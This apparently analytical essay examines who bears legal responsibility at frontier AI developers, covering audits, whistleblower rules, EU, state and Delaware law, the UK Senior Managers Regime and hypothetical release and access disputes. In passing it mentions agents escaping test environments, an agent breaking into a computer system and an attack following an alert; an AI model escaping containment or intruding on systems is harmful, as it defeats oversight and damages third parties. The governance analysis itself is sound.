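OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees for safety, so the auditor is the larger addition for them. Auditors are good at determining whether a company followed its own procedures. An auditor could check, for example, whether every model that outsiders used had a signed decision file, whether anyone changed a pass mark after seeing the results, and whether an order to shut down a system had worked. Auditors are less able to say whether the officers were right to accept a risk, because there is no agreed standard for that judgment.

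The audit's usefulness will depend on who hires the auditor and who reads the findings. If the chief executive chooses the firm and receives the report, he learns about problems he may already know of. If the board committee does both, it gains a source of information that doesn't pass through him. The accord's two main parts would then support each other. But leaving aside laws that require audits, a company that ignored its auditor would break only a voluntary promise.

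### Staff who report concerns

Directors, trustees and reviewers all depend on somebody inside the company noticing a problem and telling them. At Anthropic, a complaint about the RSO goes to a director, who could be Dario or Daniela Amodei. The policy should instead send these complaints to the safety and risk committee, along with any about the chief executive.

California's SB 53 goes further than Anthropic's policy in some respects. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting that it has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe this, but not proof. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company who has authority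 over them or the power to investigate.

The largest developers must also run an internal channel where these employees can report anonymously, and must give the person who made a report monthly updates on what the company is doing about it. The company must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. An allegation against a chief executive can therefore reach the other directors without going through him, which Anthropic's policy does not ensure.

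The protection has gaps. A product engineer who happens to discover a danger may not count as someone responsible for safety risks, although she could still use California's general law for employees who report illegal conduct. SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow only the framework it publishes to comply with the law, and OpenAI's is the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. Not For Private Gain notes that the promise to stop developing a model at the Critical threshold appears only in the older Preparedness Framework. Breaking that promise might not by itself violate the law, so an employee who reported it might have to show reasonable cause to believe that there was a catastrophic danger.

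SB 53 would help the biologist who doubted Heron's filters more than either company's procedures would. The law covers her because assessing such risks is her job, and she could take her evidence to the attorney general if her managers ignored it. But she would need reasonable cause to believe in a specific and substantial danger, and an inconclusive trial might not give her that. Staff with doubts that fall short of this standard need a way to reach someone who will listen before the launch.

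Quarterly reports to directors are also too slow for an incident. The attack on Hugging Face came two weeks after the alert on June 27, so a concern filed on the day of the alert might not have reached OpenAI's directors until after the attack. A developer should give every employee the phone number of one outside director, who should be able to order a pause until the committee meets.

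## Legal duties and personal liability

Directors and trustees can overrule or remove an officer, but only a court or a regulator can fine her, and only a court can send her to prison. The new AI laws rarely provide for either penalty. They set duties for the company, let it choose which staff will carry them out, and fine the company if nobody does. An officer's own duties come mainly from company law, and even when she breaches them, her employer or its insurer may pay on her behalf.

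### The European code

The European Union's Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, has the most detailed rules on who inside a developer should do what. It concerns systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories commit to assigning four responsibilities:

- **Oversight:** a board committee or another independent body supervises how the company handles risk.
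- **Ownership:** the executives who run research or product development manage the risks their work creates, and the response to serious incidents.
- **Support and monitoring:** at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors the process and conducts risk assessments.
- **Assurance:** an internal auditor or someone similar advises the board on whether the process is adequate.

The monitoring executive must not also be responsible for research or product development. Jared Kaplan would not have met this requirement when he was both Anthropic's chief science officer and its responsible scaling officer. OpenAI, which put its safety teams under a vice president of research in July 2026, would need someone other than that vice president as its monitoring executive.

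A signatory that follows all four points is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly, but a signatory can instead choose another structure and argue that it suits its organisation. The commitment on resources leaves less room for argument, because signatories must ensure that their boards oversee whether the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

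Signatories also commit to keeping track of the key decisions in their risk management so that they can show them to the EU's AI Office on request. This is the closest AI regulation comes to a duty to keep a decision file.

The Code has no penalties of its own. But under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act has no matching fine for the executive who made the decision.

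### Three American states

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) applies most of its duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, their internal governance practices and how they review risk assessments when deciding to release a model. The law does not require a safety officer, a second signature or a board committee. A company could comply by writing that its chief executive decides after taking advice, and then following that procedure.

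A developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law, so a vague framework is safer for the company than a precise one. For example, if a developer promises an independent officer with a right to refuse, the attorney general can enforce that promise. New York's version may reduce this problem a little. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, whereas California requires them to describe how they "approach" it.

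The Illinois General Assembly passed a third law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in 2026. It imposes the same governance duty from January 1, 2028 and adds an annual independent audit. The table compares the penalties, including those under the European rules.

| Law | Maximum penalty on the company | Could a penalty reach an officer? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
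| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Only arguably, through a daily fine for failing to file a form |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York, on slightly stronger wording |

New York and Illinois both allow a fine of $1,000 a day against "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a large frontier model without a current disclosure statement, and both define a person to include an individual. A regulator might argue that an officer who approves a release deploys the model. But the duty to file belongs to the developer, and New York counts the days on which "the entity" fails to file, which suggests a company, while Illinois counts those on which "the person" fails to file. Even if the argument succeeded, an officer who approved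 a dangerous model would not owe this fine as long as the company had filed its statement.

The fines on companies are small. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, or about 17 hours of revenue, for the smallest company that the main duties cover. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) presented this penalty, together with protection for whistleblowers, as the law's contribution to accountability. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York also reduced its maximum fines, from $10 million and $30 million.

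Only the state attorney general can sue for the main penalties, so an injured person can't use these laws to claim compensation. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will enforce the disclosure rules and may add reporting requirements. That department already requires the banks and insurers it regulates to file a yearly statement on their cybersecurity compliance, signed by the chief executive and the head of information security. New York could still make individuals answerable if the new office required a similar statement from AI developers, because a named person would then have to vouch for the framework.

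### Audits of the officer's power

According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an independent audit. The auditor must produce a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for its safety duties. An outsider will therefore have to examine whether the safety officer has real power, which no other American statute described here requires.

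A competent auditor could ask how often the officer had refused a release, who could overrule her, and whether she saw the raw test results. The law gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

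The developer still chooses the auditor, which carries risks. The law also does not penalise a poor audit result in itself. If an auditor found that the safety officer had no power, the company would satisfy the audit requirement by publishing that finding, although it could still face a fine if its framework had promised her more power. The lead auditor must sign the report to certify its results, but the law does not require anyone at the developer to do the same. On paper, the auditor therefore takes more personal responsibility than the officer who approved the model.

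California has since passed two laws on auditors. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 establishes how outside organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, while AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Before SB 813 passed, a California State Assembly analysis said that a state agency would designate auditors with proven expertise as "independent verification organizations", which could check a model against state law or a more advanced safety standard. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) indicates that AB 1405 began with a similar aim, and describes minimum standards for audits under any state statute.

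These laws should make it easier to find a credible auditor, but they don't appear to require developers to hire one. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813 a framework for third-party assessments. Neither it nor CIO Dive's account of the two laws mentions a penalty for a developer's officers.

### Officers' duties in Delaware

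Delaware's courts have developed a duty of oversight that applies to individuals, beginning with directors. In the *Caremark* case of 1996, the Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing important information to them. The state's supreme court later defined two ways to breach this duty. Directors can fail to set up any such system, or set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, for instance by ignoring warnings.

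Both breaches require bad faith, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. For years, judges dismissed almost every such claim. In 2019, the supreme court let one proceed in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people. It did so because Blue Bell's board allegedly had no committee and no regular process for overseeing food safety, the most important risk in its business.

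Model safety is at least as central to an AI developer. Since Anthropic and OpenAI both have board committees for it, a shareholder would probably have to rely on the second kind of breach. A board that learned several times that agents were escaping from their test environments, and did nothing, would risk being found in breach.

The Court of Chancery extended the duty to officers in January 2023. Shareholders of McDonald's had sued David Fairhurst, its former global head of human resources, alleging that he ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court held that officers must gather information about the part of the business they run and report serious warnings upward. It denied his motion to dismiss the claim but did not find him liable. In March it dismissed the related claims against the directors.

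For a safety officer, that part of the business is the safety of the models. If her staff tell her that a filter on biological weapons has stopped working and she deliberately keeps this from the chief executive and the board, she could be liable even if she never approved a release. Making the RSO an officer in the legal sense would help protect her from dismissal, and would also bring her more clearly under this duty.

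Delaware law also creates more legal risk for individuals under state AI statutes than the statutes' penalties suggest. Delaware courts treat knowingly causing a company to break the law as bad faith, even when breaking it is profitable. An officer who knowingly approves a release that the company's SB 53 framework forbids may be causing the company to break the law, which would expose her to a claim that the California statute does not provide.

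### Limits on damages

A claim for breach of these duties usually belongs to the company, because the company suffered the loss, and the board decides whether to bring it. A shareholder can sue on the company's behalf (a derivative suit), but normally has to show that too many directors have conflicts of interest for the board to decide fairly, which makes it hard to sue an officer whose board is friendly but legally independent.

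A Delaware company's charter can reduce the risk further by freeing directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Since 2022, Delaware has also let charters protect certain officers, but not from claims by the company or from derivative suits. This protection covers people in posts such as chief executive, chief financial officer and top lawyer, the highest-paid executives named in public filings, and others who have agreed in writing to count as officers for this purpose. An RSO outside those groups should ask for such an agreement before accepting the job.

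Directors and officers may not have to pay personally even when a claim against them succeeds. A company can generally cover the legal costs of an officer who acted in good faith. In a derivative suit, it cannot normally reimburse the damages, because they are owed to the company itself, but insurance can cover them. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, shareholders sued Boeing's directors over their oversight of the plane. The directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

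Public benefit status gives the people who run a company more discretion. Directors meet their duties when they balance profit against the public benefit, provided they are informed and have no personal conflict, unless no person of sound judgement would have approved their decision. This protects a director who delays a model's release as well as one who releases it because she thinks the benefits justify the risk. The statute's wording covers directors, so it is less certain how far it protects officers.

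The same status lets only shareholders sue over that balance, and together the plaintiffs must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Two per cent of a $100 billion company is $2 billion, so listing a company of that size lowers the threshold a thousandfold. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore exposed its directors to many more potential plaintiffs. Someone injured by a model would have to sue for negligence or under another law, and would usually sue the company, which has more money than its directors.

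### What the listing adds

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must personally certify that, as far as they know, each quarterly and annual report contains no material falsehood. They must also certify that they have evaluated the controls that bring important information to them. If they knowingly certify a report that doesn't meet the legal requirements, they can go to prison for up to 10 years, or up to 20 if they do so wilfully.

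These certificates cover what investors are told, not whether a model is safe. Still, a serious incident can affect the share price, so Dario Amodei now has a personal legal reason to make sure he hears bad news. The officers and directors behind a share offering can also be liable to investors for material errors in the registration statement, unless they investigated with reasonable care. The RSO's post does not itself require signing either document. If Anthropic's finance chief had to rely on the RSO's word about an incident, he could ask for a written internal certificate, which many companies already collect from their managers.

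### Joseph Sullivan and Timothy Brown

In November 2016 hackers told Uber that they had taken data on about 57 million riders and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber, and Joseph Sullivan, the company's chief security officer, had recently testified to it under oath. His team paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward researchers for reporting flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber did not tell the FTC or the people affected until a year later, when a new chief executive disclosed the breach and dismissed Sullivan.

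A jury convicted him in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. He received three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and 200 hours of community service. The federal appeals court in San Francisco upheld the conviction in March 2025. It rejected his argument that there was no felony to conceal because the agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact.

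Prosecutors did not charge Sullivan with failing to prevent the breach. His case is more relevant to incident decisions than to release decisions, and it also matters when victims want secrecy, as some do. A developer whose agent broke into a computer system could not safely assume that a later agreement with the owner had made the break-in lawful. Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive in 2016, knew of the payment and was not charged, so the case also shows that the specialist who handled an incident can be held criminally liable when the person above him is not.

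The other case began with weak security at SolarWinds, an American software company. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates, which went to thousands of customers, including government departments. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown. It accused them of misleading investors about the company's defences.

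In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the SEC's case, including the claims about what SolarWinds had told investors after discovering the attack. He let the SEC continue with a fraud claim about a security statement on the company's website. The SEC alleged that the statement described strong password and access controls while staff were discussing serious weaknesses internally. The SEC dropped the whole case in November 2025 and cannot sue again over the same claims. Brown paid no penalty but had spent two years as a defendant.

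The surviving claim should interest AI developers because a system card is also a public statement about safety. An officer who approved a card claiming that a safeguard worked, while her own staff were reporting that it failed, would be in a position like Brown's. However, the SEC dropped the claim before trial, so nobody knows whether it would have succeeded.

### The British alternative

After the 2008 financial crisis, Parliament found that senior bankers had escaped responsibility because nobody could establish who had been in charge of what. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016 for banks and later expanded to most financial firms, is meant to establish this in advance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, run it together.

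A firm needs a regulator's approval before someone takes up a senior post, and its application includes a statement of what that person will be responsible for managing. The FCA's *SYSC 26.2 Purpose* says that a senior manager must be accountable for every area of a firm's activities, "without any gaps". If the firm then breaks a rule, the regulator can punish the manager responsible for that area if it proves that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take. An earlier plan would have made managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but the Treasury announced in October 2015 that it would drop this requirement.

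Regulators have published few fines against senior managers, and these are small compared with the fines on firms. The first, in May 2018, was against Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays. He paid £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter, so the case concerned his own conduct rather than his management of others.

The case of Carlos Abarca is closer to a model release. He was chief information officer of TSB, a bank that moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018. The system failed, and many customers could not use their accounts. The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB's main supplier was ready, because he relied too readily on the supplier's assurances. It fined him £81,620 in April 2023, five years after the failure. TSB had paid £48.65 million in fines, about 600 times as much.

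There have been too few cases to show that the regime deters bad decisions. Most firms surveyed for the PRA's own 2020 review said it had improved behaviour, but they may have been influenced by the fact that they were answering their regulator. The written statements of responsibility may do more good than the fines, because a manager who knows she is responsible for an area has a reason to ask questions about it.

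Some in the industry regard the regime as slow and costly. In July 2025 the Treasury and the two regulators proposed to require advance approval for fewer posts, give firms more time to fill a vacancy temporarily, and decide applications faster. The proposals kept the duty to take reasonable steps. An AI version could start from this narrower design and require approval for only two or three posts at each developer.

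### An approval with two tests missing

In this hypothetical case, a listed Delaware public benefit corporation has annual revenue of $10 billion. Its published framework requires five tests of hacking ability before any release. When its new model, Plover, is due to launch, staff have finished three of the tests, with good results, and the other two would take three more weeks. The safety officer knows this, believes that Plover is safe, and approves the release. Two months later, criminals use Plover to shut down a hospital's computers, causing $40 million in damage but no injuries. The table assumes that every law is in force.

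| Regime | The company | The officer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A fine of up to $300 million if it failed to assess and reduce the risk as the Act requires | No fine |
| California, New York and Illinois | Up to $1 million in each state for breaking its framework | No fine |
| Delaware company law | May sue her for its losses | Liable if she acted in bad faith, and possibly if she was grossly careless |
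| Securities law | Liable if it misled investors | Liable if she knowingly misled them herself |
| Federal criminal law | No crime in the release itself | No crime, unless she later conceals evidence from federal investigators |
| British regime, if it covered AI | A fine | A fine or a ban if she failed to take reasonable steps |

If the company also published a report claiming that staff had completed all five tests, each state could treat that claim as another violation, and the total for the three states would rise from $3 million to $10 million. The hospital would receive none of this money. If the framework had let the officer waive a test for good reasons, there might have been no violation, which again favours companies with looser rules.

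Her liability under Delaware law depends on what she thought the framework meant. If she knew it forbade the release, a court could find that she knowingly made the company break the law. If she honestly but wrongly thought it gave her discretion, she was careless at worst. An email asking the lawyers whether she could approve Plover, with their answer, might be the decisive evidence, but a shareholder would have to obtain it. In 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' rights to inspect company records, mainly to formal papers such as minutes and board materials, so a decision file that never reached the directors could be hard to get.

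The British regulator would instead ask whether she found out what the missing tests were for, and whether she could have released Plover to a few trusted customers for three weeks. If she signed because a colleague assured her that the last two tests were a formality, she would be in much the same position as Abarca. If she looked into the missing tests, limited the release and recorded why, she would have a good defence even though the hospital suffered the same harm.

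### Deterrence and its costs

Suppose launching Plover three weeks early earned the company $20 million, and the company had a 50 per cent chance of being caught. A fine would have to exceed $40 million to make the early launch unprofitable. The three states' maximum of $3 million for the framework breach is far below this. The simplest improvement would be larger fines on companies, set as a share of revenue as in Europe. These would not require anyone to decide which employee was to blame.

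Personal liability helps where the company and the executive have different interests. A chief executive may gain from a successful launch and leave before the company pays a fine, but a professional ban or a fine that insurance does not cover would still affect them after they left. For this reason the UK's Financial Conduct Authority forbids firms to insure anyone against its fines. If a rule let the employer pay an executive's fine, it would mostly punish shareholders, as a fine on the company does.

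The same threat could do harm if applied to the safety officer. An officer with a fixed salary and no shares, the best arrangement for avoiding a financial conflict, gains nothing from a release. If approving Plover carried a 1 per cent chance of a $200,000 fine, her expected loss would be $2,000, while refusing would cost her nothing as long as her job was secure. She might therefore refuse a model worth millions to its users. She might also avoid writing down doubts that a regulator could later use against her, or demand so many outside opinions that no decision was really hers.

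The heaviest personal liability should fall on the chief executive, who has the most to gain from a launch, especially if they override the safety officer's refusal. The safety officer should be liable for concealing evidence, knowingly breaking the framework, or failing to take reasonable steps to inform herself, but not merely because an approved model caused harm. A regulator should treat reasons she recorded before the release as evidence in her favour, to encourage her to write them down. She should also have to justify long delays to the board, so that refusing a release carries a burden too.

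Recruitment is the best argument for moving slowly on personal liability. Few people can judge a frontier model, and most of them can earn more in research, with equity and little legal risk. The prospect of spending two years as a defendant, as Brown did, might deter such a candidate more than the fine at the end. A developer can offer to pay for her legal defence without promising to pay any fine, and can state in writing what she is responsible for, so that she isn't blamed for other people's decisions.

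## Testing whether public-law fairness rules already apply

Shareholders can sue over an officer's duties under company law, and state attorneys general can enforce the new AI statutes, but neither gives much help to a person whose request one of these officers refuses. When a government agency refuses someone a licence, public law (the rules that control official power) usually lets the applicant challenge a biased or irrational decision. Whether someone can challenge an AI developer's refusal in the same way depends on which country's law applies and how closely the company works with the government.

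Suppose a Californian developer reserves the strongest hacking abilities of its model, Curlew, for people it has approved, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra. Nadia, a security researcher who tests hospitals' computer systems, applies for access. The company refuses without giving a reason. Its software may have mistaken her for an attacker. OpenAI, for example, monitors accounts to tell attackers from legitimate researchers, according to Outlook Business' *US Gives Green Light to OpenAI's GPT-5.6*. But Nadia also discovers that the manager who refused her is married to a partner in a rival testing firm that has access.

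### What the standards require

The rule against bias prevents people from deciding matters in which they have a disqualifying interest or appear partial. The right to be heard requires an official to tell the person affected what the objection is and let her answer it, normally before the decision is final. This rarely requires a trial. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court weighed what the person stood to lose, how far more procedure would reduce the risk of a mistake, and the burden it would place on the government. If software has mistaken Nadia for an attacker, an email asking her to explain her activity would take very little effort and might correct the mistake.

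English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, though courts require them where withholding them would be unfair. American federal agencies must usually give a brief explanation when they deny a written application. Without reasons, Nadia can't tell whether the company misread her record or whether the manager was protecting his wife's firm.

Review for rationality concerns the decision itself, but judges do not ask whether they would have approved Nadia. An English court intervenes if no reasonable authority could have reached the decision, or if the reasoning contains a serious flaw. An American court can set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary if, for instance, the agency ignored an important part of the problem. Courts would often uphold a cautious refusal, because hacking tools are dangerous in the wrong hands, but they would probably overturn a refusal based on a criminal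 conviction that Nadia does not have.

### Bias and necessity

The English test for bias, from *Porter v Magill* (2001), is whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility that the decision-maker was biased. John Magill, an auditor, was investigating Westminster City Council, which had been selling homes in marginal wards in the hope of gaining Conservative voters. He announced his provisional findings at a press conference before the people he accused had answered them. The House of Lords thought the press conference was a mistake but found no real possibility of bias.

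A direct financial interest in a case automatically disqualifies an English judge. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside the Lord Chancellor's ruling in favour of a canal company because he owned shares in it, although nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him.

The American constitutional test is harder to meet. In *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal* (2009), a jury had awarded $50 million against a coal company. While the company prepared its appeal, its chairman spent $3 million helping to elect a judge to West Virginia's highest court. The new judge refused to stand aside and joined the 3–2 majority that overturned the award. The US Supreme Court stressed that the facts were extreme and held 5–4 that the Constitution required him to stand aside because the risk of actual bias was too high.

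If these tests applied to the company, an English court would probably find that the manager should not have decided Nadia's application, since an observer who knew about his marriage could easily suspect him of keeping out a competitor to his wife's firm. An American court might ask how much the firm could gain by excluding one freelancer and conclude that the risk was tolerable.

The rule of necessity lets a conflicted person decide when nobody else can. In *Dimes*, the Lord Chancellor had to sign a document before the case could reach the House of Lords. The judges accepted his signature, despite his shares, because only he could sign. In *United States v. Will* (1980), the Supreme Court decided a case about federal judges' pay because every federal judge had the same interest in it.

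A developer whose senior staff all own shares might argue that necessity allows them to approve a release. The argument would be weak if the company could have appointed someone qualified who owned no shares. The same argument would not help the manager, because a colleague could have read Nadia's application.

### State action in the United States

The US Constitution requires the government to provide due process. Under the state action doctrine, private companies do not have to, with narrow exceptions. *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) concerned a private non-profit that New York City had chosen to run public-access television channels. The non-profit suspended two producers after they made a film criticising it, and they sued, claiming it had violated their right to free speech. The Supreme Court ruled against them five to four.

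The court recognised that a private body can be a state actor if it performs a function that only government has traditionally performed, if the government compels its action, or if it acts jointly with the government. Running elections meets the traditional-function test, but supplying electricity does not. Running public-access channels does not meet it either, according to Willamette Law Online's summary of *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). A government licence, contract or monopoly does not by itself make a private body a state actor, and neither does extensive regulation, as Justia's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) explains.

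Nadia would therefore probably lose. Private companies have long chosen whom to trust with security tools, although governments control access to some dangerous goods. Even if a law required the company to vet its customers, not every refusal would count as government action.

*Brooks v. TikTok*, decided on January 13, 2026, supports this view. A user claimed that federal pressure had made TikTok a state actor when it closed his accounts. A federal court in California dismissed the claim because he had not traced TikTok's actions to any government demand to suppress particular views. He had no lawyer, so the case did not test the strongest version of the argument. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *TikTok Isn’t a U.S. State Actor (So Far)* (2026) calls the outcome fragile because deeper government involvement in the company could reverse it.

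No American court appears to have held that an AI developer became a state actor by refusing someone access. *AI Systems as State Actors*, a 2019 *Columbia Law Review* article, argues that courts should extend the state action doctrine to companies whose AI systems directly influence government decisions. If a welfare agency used Curlew to decide who received benefits, a claimant could use this argument against the developer. That argument would not help Nadia, because the company made its own decision about its own product.

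### The public-function test in England

When English courts decide whether they can review a body's decisions, they can consider what the body does as well as the legal source of its power. The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *R v Panel on Takeovers and Mergers ex parte Datafin plc* (1987). The Takeover Panel regulated company takeovers in the City of London, though no statute had created it. The Panel dismissed a bidder's complaint that its rivals had broken the Panel's code, and the bidder asked the court to review that decision. The court held that it could, but found nothing wrong with the decision.

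The court looked for a "public element" in the Panel's work and found one for three reasons, according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 15 Notes on key cases*: the Panel operated as part of the government's system of regulation, statutory powers and penalties supported it, and the people it regulated had no remedy in private law. According to Barnett, a government department could have exercised the Panel's functions if the Panel had not existed.

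The test does not cover bodies whose power comes only from agreement. The Barrister Group's *What is a public body for purposes of judicial review* gives private arbitration as an example. The Court of Appeal applied this limit in 1992, when the Aga Khan challenged the Jockey Club's disqualification of his winning horse. The court accepted that the government might have had to regulate racing if the club had not done so, but it refused to review the decision because the club's power over him came from his agreement to its rules.

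In the English case closest to Nadia's, the Court of Appeal held in 2003 that it could review a company's refusal to give a trout farmer a place at Hampshire's farmers' markets. The county council had run the markets itself before setting up the company to take them over, and they were held on publicly owned land. Administrative Law Matters' *Datafin Redux* cites this case for the criticism that the "public element" test is very broad and perhaps question-begging. A judge who already thinks a decision is public can usually find a public element in it.

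Even a generous judge would struggle to find grounds for applying public-law fairness rules in Nadia's case, because no public authority set up the Curlew programme or gave it a function. She may not have agreed to anything that covers the restricted features, but that alone doesn't give her a public-law claim, just as customers have none when a shop refuses to serve them.

If Nadia already had a contract governed by English law, she might do better under its terms. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), a contract let an employer decide whether a sailor had died by suicide, a finding that would deprive his widow of a payment. The Supreme Court held that the employer had to decide rationally and had not done so. If Nadia's contract gave the company discretion over access, a court might hold the company to the same standard. But if a clause gave the company an unrestricted right to refuse, this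 argument might not be available.

### Fair procedure in California

California gives Nadia a better chance, because its common law imposes a duty of fairness directly on some private organisations. The California Supreme Court's *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Insurance Company* (2000) traces this duty to two late nineteenth-century cases about people expelled from membership organisations.

In 1992 the insurer MetLife told Louis Potvin, an obstetrician, that it was removing him from its list of preferred doctors. His contract allowed either side to end the arrangement without cause, and MetLife at first gave no reason. When he pressed for one, it cited his history of malpractice claims. The court held, by four votes to three, that the "without cause" clause did not free MetLife from the duty of fairness.

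The duty applies only if the insurer is powerful enough that removal would significantly impair an ordinary, competent doctor's ability to practise a specialty in a particular area. *State supreme court rules doctor termination illegal* quotes this condition from the court. The insurer's decision must then be "both substantively rational and procedurally fair", according to the ruling as quoted in Relias Media's *No-cause firings out, CA high court rules*.

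California's courts have extended the right to applicants as well as existing members. In *Pinsker v. Pacific Coast Society of Orthodontists* (1974), the state supreme court held that a professional society had to tell an orthodontist why it was rejecting him and give him a fair chance to respond. Nadia would need this precedent because she has never had access.

Later courts have insisted on the economic condition. In *Vaughn v. Barnett* (2011), from which the legal research company Alexi publishes an excerpt, people removed from office in an organisation lost their claim because the removal did not affect their economic interests. In 2008, a film producer also lost a challenge to his exclusion from the producers named in an Academy Award nomination. The exclusion hurt his prestige but did not stop him making films.

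Nadia's case would therefore depend on her market. Suppose eight of her ten hospital clients now insist on tests with a model as strong as Curlew, and the only other company that sells such a model has also refused her. She would then lose most of her work, and she could argue that Curlew's developer controls access to her profession. The argument would fail if three competitors were willing to serve her. She would also have to persuade the court to extend *Potvin* from medical insurance to software. *Potvin* relied on the public's interest in patients' access to doctors, and she could reasonably argue that hospital security affects the public too.

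A real refusal shows how hard the economic test could be to meet. *AI Neutrality* (2026) describes Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool used an Anthropic model by default. Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. Windsurf's case looks stronger than Nadia's because it lost a service it was already selling to its own customers. But Windsurf could offer them other developers' models, and a company has an understandable reason not to supply a rival. *AI Neutrality* proposes that lawmakers require developers to treat their business customers neutrally, so that a company like Windsurf wouldn't have to rely on *Potvin*.

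If Nadia won, the company would have to explain its concern, consider her answer, and probably have someone other than the conflicted manager decide. It could still refuse her for a good reason.

### The European Union's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services that carry or store other people's information. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million such users, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. The duties that come with the designation start in January 2027, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*.

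These duties include risk assessments, independent audits and access to data for researchers. They do not give individual users a right to reasons or a hearing. Other articles of the DSA do, but they depend on the type of service:

- Article 17 requires hosting services, which store information for users, to give reasons when they remove a user's content or suspend the user for breaking the rules.
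- Article 20 requires online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public, to run a free complaints system, and does not let them decide complaints by software alone.
- Article 21 lets a platform's users take a dispute to a certified outside body, although its decision does not bind the platform.

An AI assistant does not fit these categories neatly. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer from its model or search the web. Accounts differ on its earlier status. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that it already had the general duties for platforms and search engines, while Vermeulen and Lemoine mention only those for search engines. The difference matters because a search engine has to run the complaints system only if it is also a platform. A feature that lets users publish their own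 chatbots is closer to a platform than a private conversation is.

Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Even if they are right, that classification would not give chat users a right to complain.

Articles 17 and 20 may also not apply to Nadia's case. They cover restrictions that a service imposes because of information the user provided, such as an illegal post, whereas the company refused her a feature and may not have objected to anything she wrote. She would have a better argument if it had suspended her account because her prompts broke its terms, but she would still have to show that the service hosts her information in the relevant sense. The DSA's data access for researchers would not help either, since it would let her study the service's risks but not use its hacking tools.

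European data protection law may be more useful. If software alone rejected her application and the refusal seriously affected her livelihood, she could ask for human review and an explanation of how the software reached its decision. The company could avoid the right to human review by having a person genuinely consider each application.

### When the government shares the decision

Government involvement can turn a private refusal into a public one, depending on the kind of involvement. The table applies the American rules to Nadia's refusal.

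| What the government does | Claim against the developer | Claim against the government |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the names of users the developer chose | Very weak | Very weak |
| Tests Curlew and clears its release | Weak, since a licence alone is not state action | Weak, unless excluding people like her was a condition |
| Decides with the developer who may use it | Arguable, as joint action | Stronger, since officials took part in refusing her |
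| Orders the developer to exclude her | Arguable, as compelled action | Strongest, since officials made the decision |

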